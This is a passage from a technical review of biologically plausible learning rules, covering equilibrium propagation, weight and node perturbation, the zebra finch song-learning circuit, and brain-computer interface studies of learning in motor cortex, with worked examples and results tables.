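E = ½ Σ_i r_i² − ½ Σ_{i≠j} w_ij r_i r_j − Σ_i b_i r_i

where b_i is the outside input to neuron i. With the nudge, they settle at a minimum of F = E + βL instead, where L is half the squared output error. At a minimum, tiny shifts in the rates leave F unchanged. The slope of the settled F therefore comes only from the terms in which β or w_ij appears, and it is L with respect to β and −r_i r_j with respect to w_ij. Differentiating by one and then the other gives the same result in either order, so at β = 0

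−∂L/∂w_ij = d(r_i r_j)/dβ = d_i r_j + r_i d_j

Scellier and Bengio prove this for neurons with curved response functions too, and for any other system that settles at a smooth energy minimum.

A network of three neurons is enough to check this. Neuron 1 is the input and fires at 10. It excites neuron 2 with a weight of 0.6, and neurons 2 and 3 excite each other with a weight of 0.5. Neuron 3 is the output, with a target of 7. In the free phase, the network rests with neuron 2 firing at 8 and neuron 3 at 4, because neuron 2 receives 0.6 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 8 and neuron 3 receives 0.5 × 8 = 4.

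| | r_2 | r_3 | r_2 r_1 | r_3 r_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free phase | 8 | 4 | 80 | 32 |
| Nudged phase, β = 0.05 | 8.09 | 4.19 | 80.94 | 33.89 |
| Difference divided by β | 1.88 | 3.75 | 18.8 | 37.9 |
| Limit for a vanishing nudge | 2 | 4 | 20 | 40 |

The last row gives d_2 = 2 and d_3 = 4, followed by the exact direction of steepest descent for the two weights. Neuron 2 has no target, but feedback passes half of neuron 3's shift to it. If the target were 1 instead of 7, the products in both phases would still be large and positive, but the differences would become −18.8 and −37.1.

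For a single example, the full matrix of changes is the sum of two column-times-row products, so its rank is at most 2. Unlike a sum of plain Hebbian steps, this matrix can have a negative eigenvalue.

### When the conditions fail

Unequal weights can reverse the error signal. Suppose neuron 3 inhibits neuron 2 with a weight of −0.5, while neuron 2 still excites neuron 3. More activity in neuron 2 would still raise the output, but pulling the output up now lowers neuron 2's activity. The resulting change to w_21 is exactly the opposite of steepest descent. Under Dale's law, any excitatory and inhibitory neuron that contact each other have this mismatch in sign.

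In *Improving equilibrium propagation without weight symmetry through Jacobian homeostasis*, Laborieux and Zenke (2023) tested a convolutional network with separate feedback weights. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 60.4%, compared with 88.6% for a symmetric network. Adding a loss term that penalises unequal influence between neurons raised accuracy to 84.3% when they calculated d exactly and to 81.4% when they estimated it from two nudges. The term also helped a network whose output fed back only to the first hidden layer, so it does not require matching pairs of connections. In their version, each synapse uses only its own half of the update, d_i r_j, and weights that start out symmetric become asymmetric. The full difference of products changes both synapses in a pair equally, so weight decay could gradually remove a mismatch, as in Kolen and Pollack's scheme.

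Scellier and Bengio's simulated networks needed 20 steps to settle in the free phase with one hidden layer, 100 with two and 500 with three. If the phase stops too early, any remaining drift enters the difference between the phases, and dividing by β = 0.05 multiplies it by twenty. The theory requires the same learning rate in every layer, but Scellier and Bengio had to use a different one for each, and they suspected that imprecise settling was the reason. The nudged phase took only four to eight steps, because the signal only had to reach the first hidden layer. Physical circuits could settle far faster than a simulation, but the theory still assumes that the input stays constant while they settle.

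The nudge's size, β, can be too large or too small. In Laborieux and Zenke's tests on Fashion-MNIST, raising β from 0.05 to 0.5 increased the error rate from 15.8% to 38.4%. But noise can drown out a small nudge. In *Holomorphic Equilibrium Propagation Computes Exact Gradients Through Finite Size Oscillations*, Laborieux and Zenke (2022) added noise to every neuron of a network learning MNIST. With β = 0.1, the noise raised the error rate from 1.9% to 88.7%, which is close to guessing. With β = 0.4, the error rate with noise was 3.0%.

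A centred nudge, which pushes the output once towards the target and once away from it, cancels the largest part of the bias. In the three-neuron example, nudges of 0.05 and −0.05 together give 20.1 and 40.1, where the exact values are 20 and 40. Laborieux and Zenke's 2022 method extends this to a teaching signal that oscillates continuously. Each synapse extracts the part of r_i r_j that varies at the teaching frequency. This removes the distortions caused by a large nudge, because they appear at multiples of that frequency. With the same noise and β = 0.4, the error rate was 2.0%. The method is exact only if the neurons' activities can be complex numbers and their response functions are smooth.

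Plasticity at a synapse also has to depend on the phase. If the synapse added the two products instead of subtracting them, the result would be ordinary Hebbian learning, almost unaffected by the target. One solution is to block plasticity in the free phase and then, during the nudge, change the weight in proportion to the rate at which r_i r_j changes. The total weight change is then proportional to the difference in r_i r_j between the phases, and the synapse never has to reverse the sign of its plasticity.

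In *Two-State Dynamical Synapses as a Physical Substrate for Equilibrium Propagation*, Liu and Grollier (2026) designed a model synapse that works this way. A fast internal variable follows the product of the two activities, and its changes during the nudge drive a slow variable that stores the weight. The error rate on MNIST was 2.24%, compared with 2.28% for the standard form of the same continuous rule. The synapse retains the earlier product without separate storage, but a signal to the whole network must still switch learning on when the nudge begins.

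### The largest trained networks

By 2026 simulated networks trained with equilibrium propagation came close to backpropagation on fairly large image tasks. Sankar Vinayak E P (2025), in *Scaling Equilibrium Propagation to Deeper Neural Network Architectures*, trained a 13-layer Hopfield network with connections that skip layers. Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026), in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, were the first to reach full-size ImageNet. The table gives the percentage of test images for which the network's first choice was correct:

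| Source | Network | Task | Equilibrium propagation | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laborieux and Zenke (2022) | 5-layer Hopfield | ImageNet, 32 × 32 pixels | 36.5% | 37.2% |
| Sankar Vinayak E P | 13-layer Hopfield | CIFAR-10 | 93.9% | Comparable |
| Kerjan and colleagues | 5-layer predictive coding | ImageNet, 32 × 32 pixels | 40.0% | 40.2% |
| Kerjan and colleagues | 10-layer predictive coding | ImageNet, 224 × 224 pixels | 66.2% | 67.7% |

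Only the Hopfield networks subtract products of firing rates. In a predictive coding network, each layer predicts the activity of the next, and the energy is half the sum of the squared mismatches. The free phase needs one forward pass, after which every mismatch is zero. The nudge creates mismatches, which travel back through the same weights that made the predictions, and each weight changes by a mismatch times presynaptic activity. The full-size ImageNet result therefore shows that nudging and settling can provide accurate gradients in a deep network, but not that two plain Hebbian phases can do so at that scale.

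Predictive coding networks can also learn to generate images. In *PotentialEP* (Gower, 2026), the updates from equilibrium propagation had an alignment of 0.9998 with backpropagation's. After training on CIFAR-10, the network scored 3.64 on the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better), while backpropagation scored 3.54.

Physical hardware is far behind. Kerjan and colleagues list demonstrations of equilibrium propagation and its variants in networks of resistors, memristors (components whose resistance depends on past current) and elastic parts, and on a D-Wave machine, which searches for low-energy states of a magnetic system. All were very small. In one resistor experiment, Dillavou and colleagues built two copies of the network so that the free and taught states existed at the same time and each component could compare them.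 Liu and Grollier note that in most physical systems of this kind, an external digital processor still calculates the weight changes. Researchers are interested in such hardware because it could save energy. According to Laborieux and Zenke, preliminary work with memristors suggests that training could take about a ten-thousandth of the energy.

### Evidence for phases in the brain

The best biological support for two-phase learning comes from spike-timing-dependent plasticity. Scellier and Bengio cite simulations in which a synapse changed in proportion to presynaptic activity times the rate of change of postsynaptic activity. This rule reproduced the usual form of spike-timing-dependent plasticity. If both synapses between two neurons follow it during the nudge and each receives the sum of their changes, that sum is the equilibrium propagation update. But many other learning rules also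 fit the spike-timing experiments, which involved no target or nudge.

Brain rhythms could in principle separate the phases. Laborieux and Zenke suggest that theta waves (4 to 8 cycles per second) and gamma waves (30 to 70) might provide the different timescales their method needs, and that the chemical messenger acetylcholine might supply a shared reference signal, though they acknowledge that the purpose of these rhythms remains unclear. In their simulations, about ten teaching cycles were enough for an accurate gradient. If theta waves were the teaching signal, ten cycles would take 1.25 to 2.5 seconds, and the input would have to stay nearly constant during that time. This might work for a fixed image, but not for speech or a fast movement.

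In *Towards Biologically Plausible Computing*, Lv, Gu and colleagues (2024) consider matched forward and feedback weights biologically implausible, along with separate training phases. Some synapses in the electric fish follow a reversed Hebbian rule, but their plasticity does not need to change sign between the animal's own answer and a correction. Equilibrium propagation needs either this change of sign or a synapse that responds to changes in activity and ignores its steady level. The second possibility can be tested, because it predicts that the synapse between two neurons firing steadily at high rates will not change. The experiments that support the lower thresholds in Alemi and colleagues' rule suggest instead that the level of activity itself determines whether a synapse strengthens or weakens.

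## Birdsong and learning from a single reward

Equilibrium propagation and the feedback schemes before it all deliver a different signal to each hidden neuron. An animal that learns from success and failure may receive a much less specific signal. Chemical messengers such as dopamine diffuse through the fluid between cells, so many synapses receive nearly the same signal at once. This shared signal does not specify which way any one synapse should change. But if the synapses or neurons vary a little at random, each can correlate its own variation with the outcome and keep the changes that helped.

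### Jittering synapses or neurons

Weight perturbation adds a small random number ξ_ij to every weight. The network performs the task with these changes, giving a loss L′, and without them, giving L. Every weight then moves in the direction of its own jitter if the loss fell, and in the opposite direction if it rose:

Δw_ij = −(η/σ²) (L′ − L) ξ_ij

where σ² is the variance of the jitter. For small jitters, the change in loss is the sum of every weight's contribution:

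L′ − L ≈ Σ_kl (∂L/∂w_kl) ξ_kl

We multiply this by ξ_ij and average over many random draws. The jitters are independent and average zero, so the product of two different jitters also averages zero. Only the term with ξ_ij² remains, and its average is σ². The average weight change is therefore −η ∂L/∂w_ij, which is gradient descent.

Node perturbation jitters the total input to each neuron instead, and uses the presynaptic rate to divide the credit among the neuron's synapses:

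Δw_ij = −(η/σ²) (L′ − L) ξ_i r_j

The same averaging gives −η r_j times the slope of the loss with respect to neuron i's total input. Raising w_ij by ε raises that input by εr_j, so the product again equals −η ∂L/∂w_ij.

The three-neuron example from the start, with rates of 10, 5 and 4 and a target of 6 for neuron 3, can serve as a check. Let the jitter to neurons 2 and 3 be 0.1 or −0.1, with η = 1:

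| Jitter to neuron 2 | Jitter to neuron 3 | Change in loss | Δw_21 | Δw_31 | Δw_32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.270 | 27.0 | 27.0 | 13.5 |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.122 | −12.2 | 12.2 | 6.1 |
| −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.118 | −11.8 | 11.8 | 5.9 |
| −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.290 | 29.0 | 29.0 | 14.5 |
| Average | | | 8 | 20 | 10 |

The averages equal the slopes found earlier, with the sign reversed. In two of the four trials w_21 moves the wrong way, because its update depends on the total change in loss, and neuron 3's jitter affected the loss more than neuron 2's did.

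### Reward-modulated Hebbian rules

Node perturbation is close to Hebbian learning because its update multiplies a presynaptic factor by a postsynaptic one. The reward sets the sign and size of the product. *Scaling Forward Gradient with Local Losses* (Ren, Kornblith and colleagues, 2022) gives a continuous version, in which the weight change is the product of presynaptic activity, the rate of change of postsynaptic activity and the rate of change of reward. Learning is then Hebbian while the reward rises and anti-Hebbian while it falls.

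A synapse may not be able to separate the neuron's jitter from the rest of its activity. Suppose it uses the whole rate, r_i = r̄_i + ξ_i, where r̄_i is the average, and multiplies by the reward R. With a steady presynaptic rate, the average of the product is

⟨R r_i r_j⟩ = R̄ r̄_i r_j + ⟨R ξ_i⟩ r_j

The last term follows the gradient. The one before it is plain Hebbian learning scaled by the average reward R̄, and it ignores the task. Subtracting the average reward removes it, which gives the usual reward-modulated Hebbian rule:

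Δw_ij = η (R − R̄) r_i r_j

Subtracting the neuron's average activity has the same effect. So a Hebbian synapse can follow the gradient on average if it receives a single signal indicating how much better or worse the outcome was than usual.

The perturbation formulas also compare each jittered trial with an undisturbed one. A noisy brain never has an undisturbed trial, but it could compare two jittered ones. According to the equations in Hara, Katahira and Okada's *Statistical Mechanics of Node-perturbation Learning with Noisy Baseline* (2017), this halves the maximum learning speed in a linear network with 100 outputs but makes the final error about 50 times smaller. Once a network performs well, almost any jitter makes it do worse than in an undisturbed trial, so comparing against an undisturbed trial penalizes almost every jitter. Comparing two equally noisy trials avoids this bias.

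### How the noise grows

The alignment between a random direction in K dimensions and any given direction is typically about 1/√K. Multiplying the random direction by the change in loss corrects the sign of its alignment with the gradient but cannot increase the size. For 1,000 neurons with 1,000 inputs each, K is 1,000 if the neurons jitter, so one trial's update has an alignment of about 0.03 with the gradient. If the synapses jitter instead, K is a million and the alignment is about 0.001.

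Averaging over trials improves the alignment slowly. Yamada and Fujiwara (2026), in *Scalable Perturbation Learning for Online Self-Supervised Learning in Echo State Networks*, give a formula for the variance that the jitter adds. For weight perturbation with jitter drawn from a bell curve, this variance is K + 1 times the squared length of the gradient, where K is the number of jittered quantities. An average over n trials therefore has an alignment of about 1/√(1 + K/n), which reaches 0.71 only when n equals K.

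What this costs in learning time depends on the task. Werfel, Xie and Seung (2003), in *Learning curves for stochastic gradient descent in linear feedforward networks*, calculated it for a single linear layer with N inputs and M outputs that sees a new random input on every trial. At the best learning rate for each method, the error shrinks per trial by a fraction of about 1/N for gradient descent, 1/(MN) for node perturbation and 1/(MN²) for weight perturbation. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, that gives:

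| Method | Alignment of one trial | Trials for the error to fall by 63% |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1 | 1,000 |
| Node perturbation | 0.03 | 1 million |
| Weight perturbation | 0.001 | 1 billion |

(Alignment here is with the gradient for the current example.) The noise matters because it limits the learning rate. Werfel and colleagues found that if all three methods use the same, very low rate, their errors fall equally fast, because the stray parts of the updates are at right angles to the gradient and barely affect the loss. When the rate was raised in a small network with a hidden layer, weight perturbation failed first and node perturbation later. Jittering all the weights at once scales no better than jittering one at a time, which allows much larger steps but changes only one weight at each step.

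### Tasks that last longer than an instant

These results made node perturbation the preferred method in models of the brain. Züge, Klos and Memmesheimer (2022), in *Weight Perturbation Learning Performs Similarly or Better than Node Perturbation*, show that its advantage depends on very short trials. A movement or a song lasts many moments, and the reward may come only at the end. Node perturbation then needs a fresh jitter for every neuron at every moment, because a constant jitter would explore only the neuron's average input. Each synapse must sum ξ_i r_j over the trial in an eligibility trace. Weight perturbation can keep the same jitter throughout, since the weights stay fixed during a trial.

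With ten output neurons and 100 time steps, node perturbation needs 1,000 jitters, which equals the number of weights from 100 inputs to those neurons. Inputs also tend to vary together. If they contain only N_eff independent patterns, most weight changes have no effect on the output, so their noise does no harm. For a task that repeats the same input sequence on every trial, Züge and colleagues found that weight and node perturbation reduce the error by the same fraction per trial at the best learning rate. That fraction is 1/(M N_eff + 2), where M is the number of output neurons, or 1/502 with M = 10 and N_eff = 50. The final error, which comes from the finite size of the jitter, is proportional to N_eff for weight perturbation and to the number of time steps T for node perturbation. Since N_eff cannot exceed T, the final error of weight perturbation is never larger, and in this example,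 with T = 100, it is half as large.

Node perturbation regains the advantage when each trial covers only part of the task. Weight perturbation also changes weights that the current trial does not use, which damages performance on other trials and slows learning by a factor of roughly the number of trials needed to cover the whole task. The network of Werfel and colleagues is the extreme case, because each random input covers only one of N dimensions.

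For simple movements, Züge and colleagues estimate about ten dimensions of neural activity and 10 to 100 independent moments per second, which leaves both weight perturbation and node perturbation plausible. They propose testing between the two by checking whether unused weights drift at random. Weight perturbation causes this drift whether or not the presynaptic neuron is active, and node perturbation does not. Synapses commonly drift at random in brains, but this has other possible causes.

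### The song circuit

A young male zebra finch memorises the song of an adult tutor and then practises, beginning with a variable babble, until its own song resembles the tutor's. The circuit for this has separate routes for producing the song and for learning it, which *Weight Transfer in the Reinforcement Learning Model of Songbird Acquisition* summarises:

```
production:  HVC → RA → motor neurons → vocal muscles
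learning:    HVC → Area X → thalamus → LMAN → RA
dopamine:    VTA → Area X
```

HVC and RA are clusters of neurons in the forebrain. HVC neurons that project to RA keep time by firing brief bursts at fixed moments in the song, and RA neurons control muscles. *A neural circuit mechanism for regulating vocal variability during song learning* therefore describes learning a song as connecting each moment to the right muscle commands. Area X is part of the basal ganglia, a set of structures involved in learning from reward, and the VTA is a dopamine centre in the midbrain. LMAN, the output of the learning route, makes the song vary.

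These parts match the terms of a perturbation rule. *A Novel Reinforcement Model of Birdsong Vocalization Learning* (Doya and Sejnowski, 1994) describes a model in which the learning route randomly perturbs synapses. The model reproduced real and artificial songs in a few hundred trials. *Gradient learning in spiking neural networks by dynamic perturbation of conductances* (Fiete and Seung, 2006) instead proposes perturbing neurons through "empiric" synapses, which deliver random spikes from outside the network.

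Fiete, Fee and Seung (2007), in *Model of birdsong learning based on gradient estimation by dynamic perturbation*, applied this idea to the song circuit, with LMAN as the source of the random input. In their model, a synapse from HVC to RA changes according to its own activity, the activity of LMAN's synapses on the same RA neuron, and a reward from an internal critic that compares the song with a memory of the tutor's song. If LMAN happens to excite an RA neuron and the song improves, the HVC synapse active at that moment strengthens, and HVC alone can later produce the same effect. The reward in the model was late, imprecise in time and could only be good or bad.

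The model still learned in what Fiete and colleagues call "a reasonable amount of time", and changing the number of neurons in HVC or RA made little difference. A simple case shows how this can be consistent with the scaling with neuron number. Suppose 1,000 RA neurons drive one muscle equally and the song depends only on their sum. One trial's update has an alignment of about 0.03 with steepest descent, but almost all the rest of the update cancels at the muscle, so the bird learns as fast as it would with a single neuron. The number of independent ways the song can be wrong then limits learning, and that number is much smaller than the number of neurons because the bird has only a few pairs of vocal muscles.

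HVC's sparse bursts also help learning. In simulations for her thesis, *Learning and coding in biological neural networks*, Fiete (2003) found that learning speed was inversely proportional to the number of bursts each HVC neuron fires per song. A neuron that bursts at two moments uses the same synapses for both, so correcting the song at one moment can make it worse at the other.

### Silencing LMAN and playing noise

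In young birds, damage to the learning route ends learning early and leaves an abnormal song, as *The Adjustment of Anterior Forebrain Pathway (AFP) to Birdsong Is Phased* reports, but adults with an established song keep it. An adult's song normally deteriorates after deafening, but damage to LMAN prevents this. LMAN therefore drives changes in the song, even harmful ones, and is not where an adult's song is stored. Bence Ölveczky, Aaron Andalman and Michale Fee found further evidence for this in 2005, when they temporarily switched LMAN off in young zebra finches and the song immediately became much less variable.

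Evren Tumer and Michael Brainard showed in 2007 that adult birds can use the remaining variation to learn. A computer measured the pitch of one syllable in each song and played a burst of white noise if the pitch was, for example, too low. The birds shifted the syllable's pitch to avoid the noise. The burst works much like the model's two-valued reward, because it marks a version of the syllable as bad without showing the bird how to improve it.

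Dopamine seems to carry that signal. In 2016 Vikram Gadagkar and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons that project to Area X. The neurons fired less after noise distorted a syllable and more when an expected distortion did not come. Their firing thus reflected how the outcome compared with expectation, like R − R̄ in the reward-modulated rule. In 2018 two groups shifted the pitch of a syllable without noise by using light to control dopamine fibres in Area X whenever the pitch was above or below a threshold.

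The simplest version of the model does not easily explain where the change first appears. In 2009 Andalman and Fee trained zebra finches with noise and then silenced LMAN. The pitch moved back towards its value before that day's training, so LMAN had been shifting the song away from the noise as well as varying it at random. By the next day, much of the shift remained when LMAN was silenced, which suggests that it had moved into the connections that produce the song. Learning from the reward thus appears to happen first in the route through Area X, and synapses in RA gradually come to store what was learned.

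If so, the synapses from HVC to RA may not need the reward. LMAN's steady push gives each RA neuron a signed teaching signal for each moment of the song, and a rule that depends only on activity could store it. *Rules and mechanisms for efficient two-stage learning in neural circuits* models this division with spiking neurons trained over 600 repetitions of the song. Young birds practise for more than a month, so even at a few hundred songs a day they would far exceed that number. For the learning to work well, the timing of LMAN's signal has to suit the plasticity rule in RA.

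Anatomical evidence supports a lasting change in RA. As the song matures, RA receives fewer and stronger connections from HVC. Simulations in *A neural circuit mechanism for regulating vocal variability during song learning* show that this change alone makes the song less variable, even if LMAN's input stays the same. None of these experiments measured how well the synaptic changes match a gradient.

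The critic also needs an explanation, because a finch practising alone gets no external reward for singing well. *Correctness is its own reward* (2025) proposes a model in which auditory neurons learn to cancel the tutor's song using a timing signal from the bird's own song circuit, much as the electric fish learns to cancel its own pulse. When the bird later sings, whatever these neurons fail to cancel is an error, and its total size can act as a negative reward.

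### Larger artificial networks

Recognising digits has many more dimensions than a short song, and it shows how expensive a single reward can become. The networks below had to classify the MNIST images, and each update used one shared number for a whole batch of images:

| Source | Method | Hidden layers | Passes through the training images | Accuracy | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
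| Züge and colleagues | Node perturbation | 1 | Not given | 86% | 95–98% |
| Züge and colleagues | Weight perturbation | 1 | 833 | 92% | 98% |
| Inoue | Weight perturbation | 1 | 10 | 90.2% | 97.4% |
| Inoue | Weight perturbation | 1 | 75,000 | 97.0% | 97.5–98% |
| Inoue | Weight perturbation | 5 | 10 | 73.1% | Not given |

The network of Züge and colleagues has 110 neurons and 79,510 weights, yet weight perturbation did better than node perturbation when batches were large. With one image per update, weight perturbation reached only 69% accuracy, whereas node perturbation's accuracy was the same at every batch size. A large batch tests a single set of weight jitters on much of the task at once.

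*Approaching Backpropagation Accuracy with Weight Perturbation on MNIST* (Inoue, 2026) reports the longest runs, which come from a 2023 master's thesis. Reaching 97.0% accuracy took 450,000 updates with 10,000 images each, or 4.5 billion image presentations. At one image per second, that would take 143 years. Training with batches of 4,000 reached 96.8% after 30,000 passes. Networks with five hidden layers were less stable and did not match backpropagation.

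Larger networks do not necessarily take longer to train. In *Scaling of hardware-compatible perturbative training algorithms*, Oripov, Dienstfrey and colleagues (2025) matched backpropagation's accuracy in networks with up to about a million weights. Estimating the gradient accurately took longer in larger networks, but the time to reach a given accuracy did not grow in proportion and often fell. Training does not need an accurate gradient, and larger networks may have more solutions to find, as in Borra and colleagues' simulations. Weights usually outnumber neurons, but neurons in a convolutional layer share weights, so weight perturbation can have fewer values to perturb than node perturbation. In one network, the first convolutional layer has 37,632 neurons but only 480 weights.

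Node perturbation normally needs 100 to 1,000 times as many training cycles as backpropagation, according to Dalm, van Gerven and Ahmad's *Node Perturbation Can Effectively Train Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (2026). They removed correlations between the inputs to every layer, which makes it easier to separate the effects of different inputs, and brought accuracy close to backpropagation's in some tests. One of their rules uses the whole difference in a neuron's activity between a quiet and a noisy run, so the neuron does not need a record of its own noise.

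Another approach is to jitter fewer quantities per reward. Yamada and Fujiwara found a task that a network can learn by jittering only as many quantities as it has inputs, however many neurons it contains. Ren and colleagues divided image classifiers into small groups of neurons, each with its own loss. These networks performed about as well as networks trained with backpropagation on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, they beat networks trained with earlier methods that avoid matched feedback weights, but did not beat those trained with backpropagation. However, each group needs its own reward, which some circuit in a brain would have to compute.

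## What brain–computer interfaces show about learning in cortex

Nobody knows exactly how each neuron in the song circuit affects the song, so nobody can calculate the gradient that its synapses would have to follow. A brain–computer interface avoids this problem. It records neurons in an animal's brain and moves a cursor on a screen according to a formula that the experimenter has chosen. In one dimension, the cursor's velocity might be

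v = Σ_i d_i r_i

where d_i is the weight that the experimenter gives to neuron i. If the cursor should move at velocity T, the loss is L = ½ (T − v)², and steepest descent changes each neuron's rate in proportion to

−∂L/∂r_i = d_i (T − v)

When the cursor is too slow, a neuron with a weight of 0.2 should fire more and a neuron with a weight of −0.1 should fire less. The experimenter knows every d_i and therefore knows each recorded neuron's error at every moment. The experimenter can also change the formula in the middle of a session, which gives every neuron a new error while its synapses are still the same. (The many unrecorded neurons that drive the recorded ones remain hidden neurons, and their errors depend on unknown connections.)

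### Mappings that monkeys can learn in a session

Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, used a brain–computer interface to test whether some patterns of neural activity are harder to learn than others. Two rhesus monkeys moved a cursor from the centre of a screen to one of eight targets while barely moving their hands. The activity of 85 to 91 units in the primary motor cortex, an area that controls movement, determined how the cursor moved. A unit was all the spikes detected on one electrode, which can come from more than one neuron.

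The firing rates of neurons in the cortex are correlated. If the rates of two neurons, r_1 and r_2, always rise and fall together, a monkey can easily control a cursor that follows r_1 + r_2, but a cursor that follows r_1 − r_2 will hardly move until the monkey learns to vary the two rates separately. At the start of each day, Sadtler and colleagues used a statistical method to find ten patterns of joint activity that captured most of the shared variation among about 90 recorded units. Combinations of these patterns form a ten-dimensional space, which the researchers called the intrinsic manifold, within the larger space of possible firing rates.

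The computer converted the firing rates into the strengths of the ten patterns, then those strengths into cursor velocity. The researchers created a within-manifold mapping by changing how the patterns moved the cursor, so the monkey could succeed by using familiar patterns for new directions. They created an outside-manifold mapping by changing how the units contributed to the patterns, so success required joint activity that the units did not normally produce.

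One monkey had 600 trials to learn each new mapping and the other had 400. In 42 sessions with within-manifold mappings, the monkeys generally regained good control, but in 54 sessions with outside-manifold mappings, their performance mostly stayed poor. After within-manifold sessions, the monkeys briefly performed worse when the original mapping returned, a sign that they had learned. This did not happen after outside-manifold sessions.

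The researchers matched the two kinds of mapping for initial difficulty, for distance from the original mapping and for how much each unit's preferred direction of movement would have to change, so none of these explains the difference. The choice of ten dimensions was not critical. The best estimate of the number of dimensions varied from day to day between 4 and 16, with an average of 9.8, but a ten-dimensional model always fitted nearly as well as the best one.

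When the monkeys did learn, they kept their existing activity patterns and reassigned them to new movements, according to a later study by Golub and colleagues that Feulner and Clopath (2021) describe in *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour*. For example, a pattern that had moved the cursor left might now move it up.

The rank of a Hebbian step limits how a network's synapses change, but the manifold is a limit on the activity the network produces. That activity could be ten-dimensional under any plasticity rule, so these results do not by themselves favour Hebbian learning.

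### New patterns and their order

With more practice, monkeys can produce neural activity patterns outside the manifold. In 2019 Emily Oby and colleagues trained monkeys on outside-manifold mappings over several days, in steps that gradually approached the final mapping. According to Feulner and Clopath's summary, the monkeys improved partly by using new patterns within the manifold and partly by using patterns outside it. Sadtler and colleagues had suggested that fast adaptation happens inside the manifold and slower skill learning outside it.

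In 2025 Oby and colleagues reported that activity in the motor cortex of monkeys passes through patterns in characteristic sequences, and that the monkeys could not reverse a sequence even when the task required it. In a simple network whose activity cycles through several patterns, the direction of the cycle depends on the differences between the weights w_ij and w_ji. The plain Hebbian rule never changes these differences, so a network that used only this rule could not learn to reverse the cycle. However, a network that learned by gradient descent might also fail given little time.

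### Why new patterns are hard to learn

One explanation is that the animal can adjust only a few inputs to its motor cortex. In the model from *A theory of brain-computer interface learning via low-dimensional control*, the animal has a small set of internal commands and learns by choosing the one that best moves the cursor. The connections within the motor cortex stay the same. No command produces activity far outside the manifold, so the animal cannot learn an outside-manifold mapping this way. A reviewer noted that this result is to be expected given the model's assumptions, which makes its agreement with the monkey results weaker evidence than it looks.

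Feulner and Clopath instead let the connections within a simulated motor cortex change. When every neuron received its correct error, the network learned within-manifold and outside-manifold mappings equally well. When they added noise to the error signals, withheld them from some neurons or fixed some of the connections, it learned the within-manifold mappings better. They concluded that the difficulty might lie in learning the feedback weights, which turn an error in the cursor's movement into an error for each neuron.

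They assumed that the brain estimates these weights by comparing its own activity with the cursor's movement. For a one-dimensional cursor, the estimate for neuron i is then proportional to the covariance of its rate with v:

m_i ∝ Σ_j C_ij d_j

where C_ij is the covariance between neurons i and j. Suppose that activity consists of a strong pattern with variance 100 and a weak pattern with variance 1. If the cursor follows only the strong pattern, the estimated feedback has an alignment of 1 with the correct feedback. If the cursor gives the weak pattern a weight of 0.995 and the strong pattern a weight of 0.1, the covariances are 0.995 and 10. The feedback then mainly changes the strong pattern, which hardly moves the cursor, and its alignment is only 0.20.

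In the simulations, six trials gave nearly as good an estimate as 50. With their estimated feedback, the networks relearned within-manifold mappings, some much better than others, but could not relearn outside-manifold mappings at all. Feulner and Clopath then inserted three intermediate mappings to imitate the monkeys' training over several days. This helped if each step started from a network that had mastered the previous mapping with correct feedback. If the network relied on its own estimates throughout, its errors accumulated and training failed. The model therefore explains the monkeys' failure within one session better than their later success.

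Peter Humphreys and colleagues argued in 2022 that gradient descent from the existing connections is enough to explain both the slower learning outside the manifold and the reuse of old patterns. A linear calculation shows how this could work. Let the network turn its inputs u into firing rates r = A u, and let learning change the inputs. One step of gradient descent changes the rates by

Δr = η A Aᵀ d (T − v)

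where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged. If the inputs vary independently and equally, A Aᵀ is the covariance matrix C. In the example with a strong and a weak pattern, the cursor's error shrinks about 50 times more slowly with the second mapping than with the first. The network amplifies changes in strong patterns, so the same small change to its inputs has more effect on the first cursor.

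Both calculations give a change in activity proportional to C d, although one learner uses a poor estimate of the feedback and the other follows the exact gradient. Recordings of activity alone may therefore not tell them apart. The explanations do differ in what would happen if the neurons received accurate errors, and in which connections change:

| Explanation | What learning changes | Effect of supplying accurate errors on outside-manifold learning | Connections within the motor cortex |
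|---|---|---|---|
| Few adjustable inputs | Commands from elsewhere in the brain | None | Stay the same |
| Inaccurate learned feedback | Connections within the motor cortex | Makes it possible | Change |
| Gradient descent | Any plastic connections | None, because the errors are already accurate and learning is merely slow | May change |

### Changes in connections

Daie, Aitken and colleagues (2026), in *Functional reorganization of motor cortex connectivity during learning*, looked for changes in connections within the motor cortex. Mice moved a reward port towards their mouths using the activity of a single neuron. The researchers typically imaged 481 neurons at once and chose a different one to control the port each day. Over the first 40 trials, the chosen neuron's average response rose 2.2-fold, while the responses of most of its neighbours changed little.

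After each session, the researchers used light to activate 100 groups of ten neurons, about 20 times each, and measured how other neurons responded. They then compared the results from consecutive days. Neurons whose activity had become more correlated during the task also tended to influence each other more strongly afterwards. In simulations, this relation appeared when learning changed connections within the motor cortex, but not when it changed only the inputs from elsewhere.

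The relation was weak, with a correlation of 0.06 across 82,000 pairings of stimulated and responding neurons, so changes in activity accounted for about 0.4% of the variation in connection changes. Noise in the measurements would lower this figure. The maps were also made a day apart, so some changes may have occurred outside the session. Still, the result counts against the theory that mice learn only by adjusting the inputs to the motor cortex.

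Daie and colleagues found that the strengthening of connections was concentrated among neurons active before the trial began. They had predicted stronger connections from neurons active just before the reward, when the port moved most, to neurons that became more active at that time, but found no such effect. In their small model, the neurons active before the trial could pass extra excitation to the rest of the network and so activate the chosen neuron later.

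Either a Hebbian rule or a rule that follows the gradient could strengthen connections between neurons whose activity becomes more correlated. A related conference abstract, *Three-factor gradient-ascent approximation explains local-circuit plasticity during BCI learning* (Aitken, Rozsa and colleagues, 2025), proposes an intermediate, three-factor rule. The reward-modulated Hebbian rule is one example of a three-factor rule, with reward as the third factor.

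### Reward learning and biased teaching

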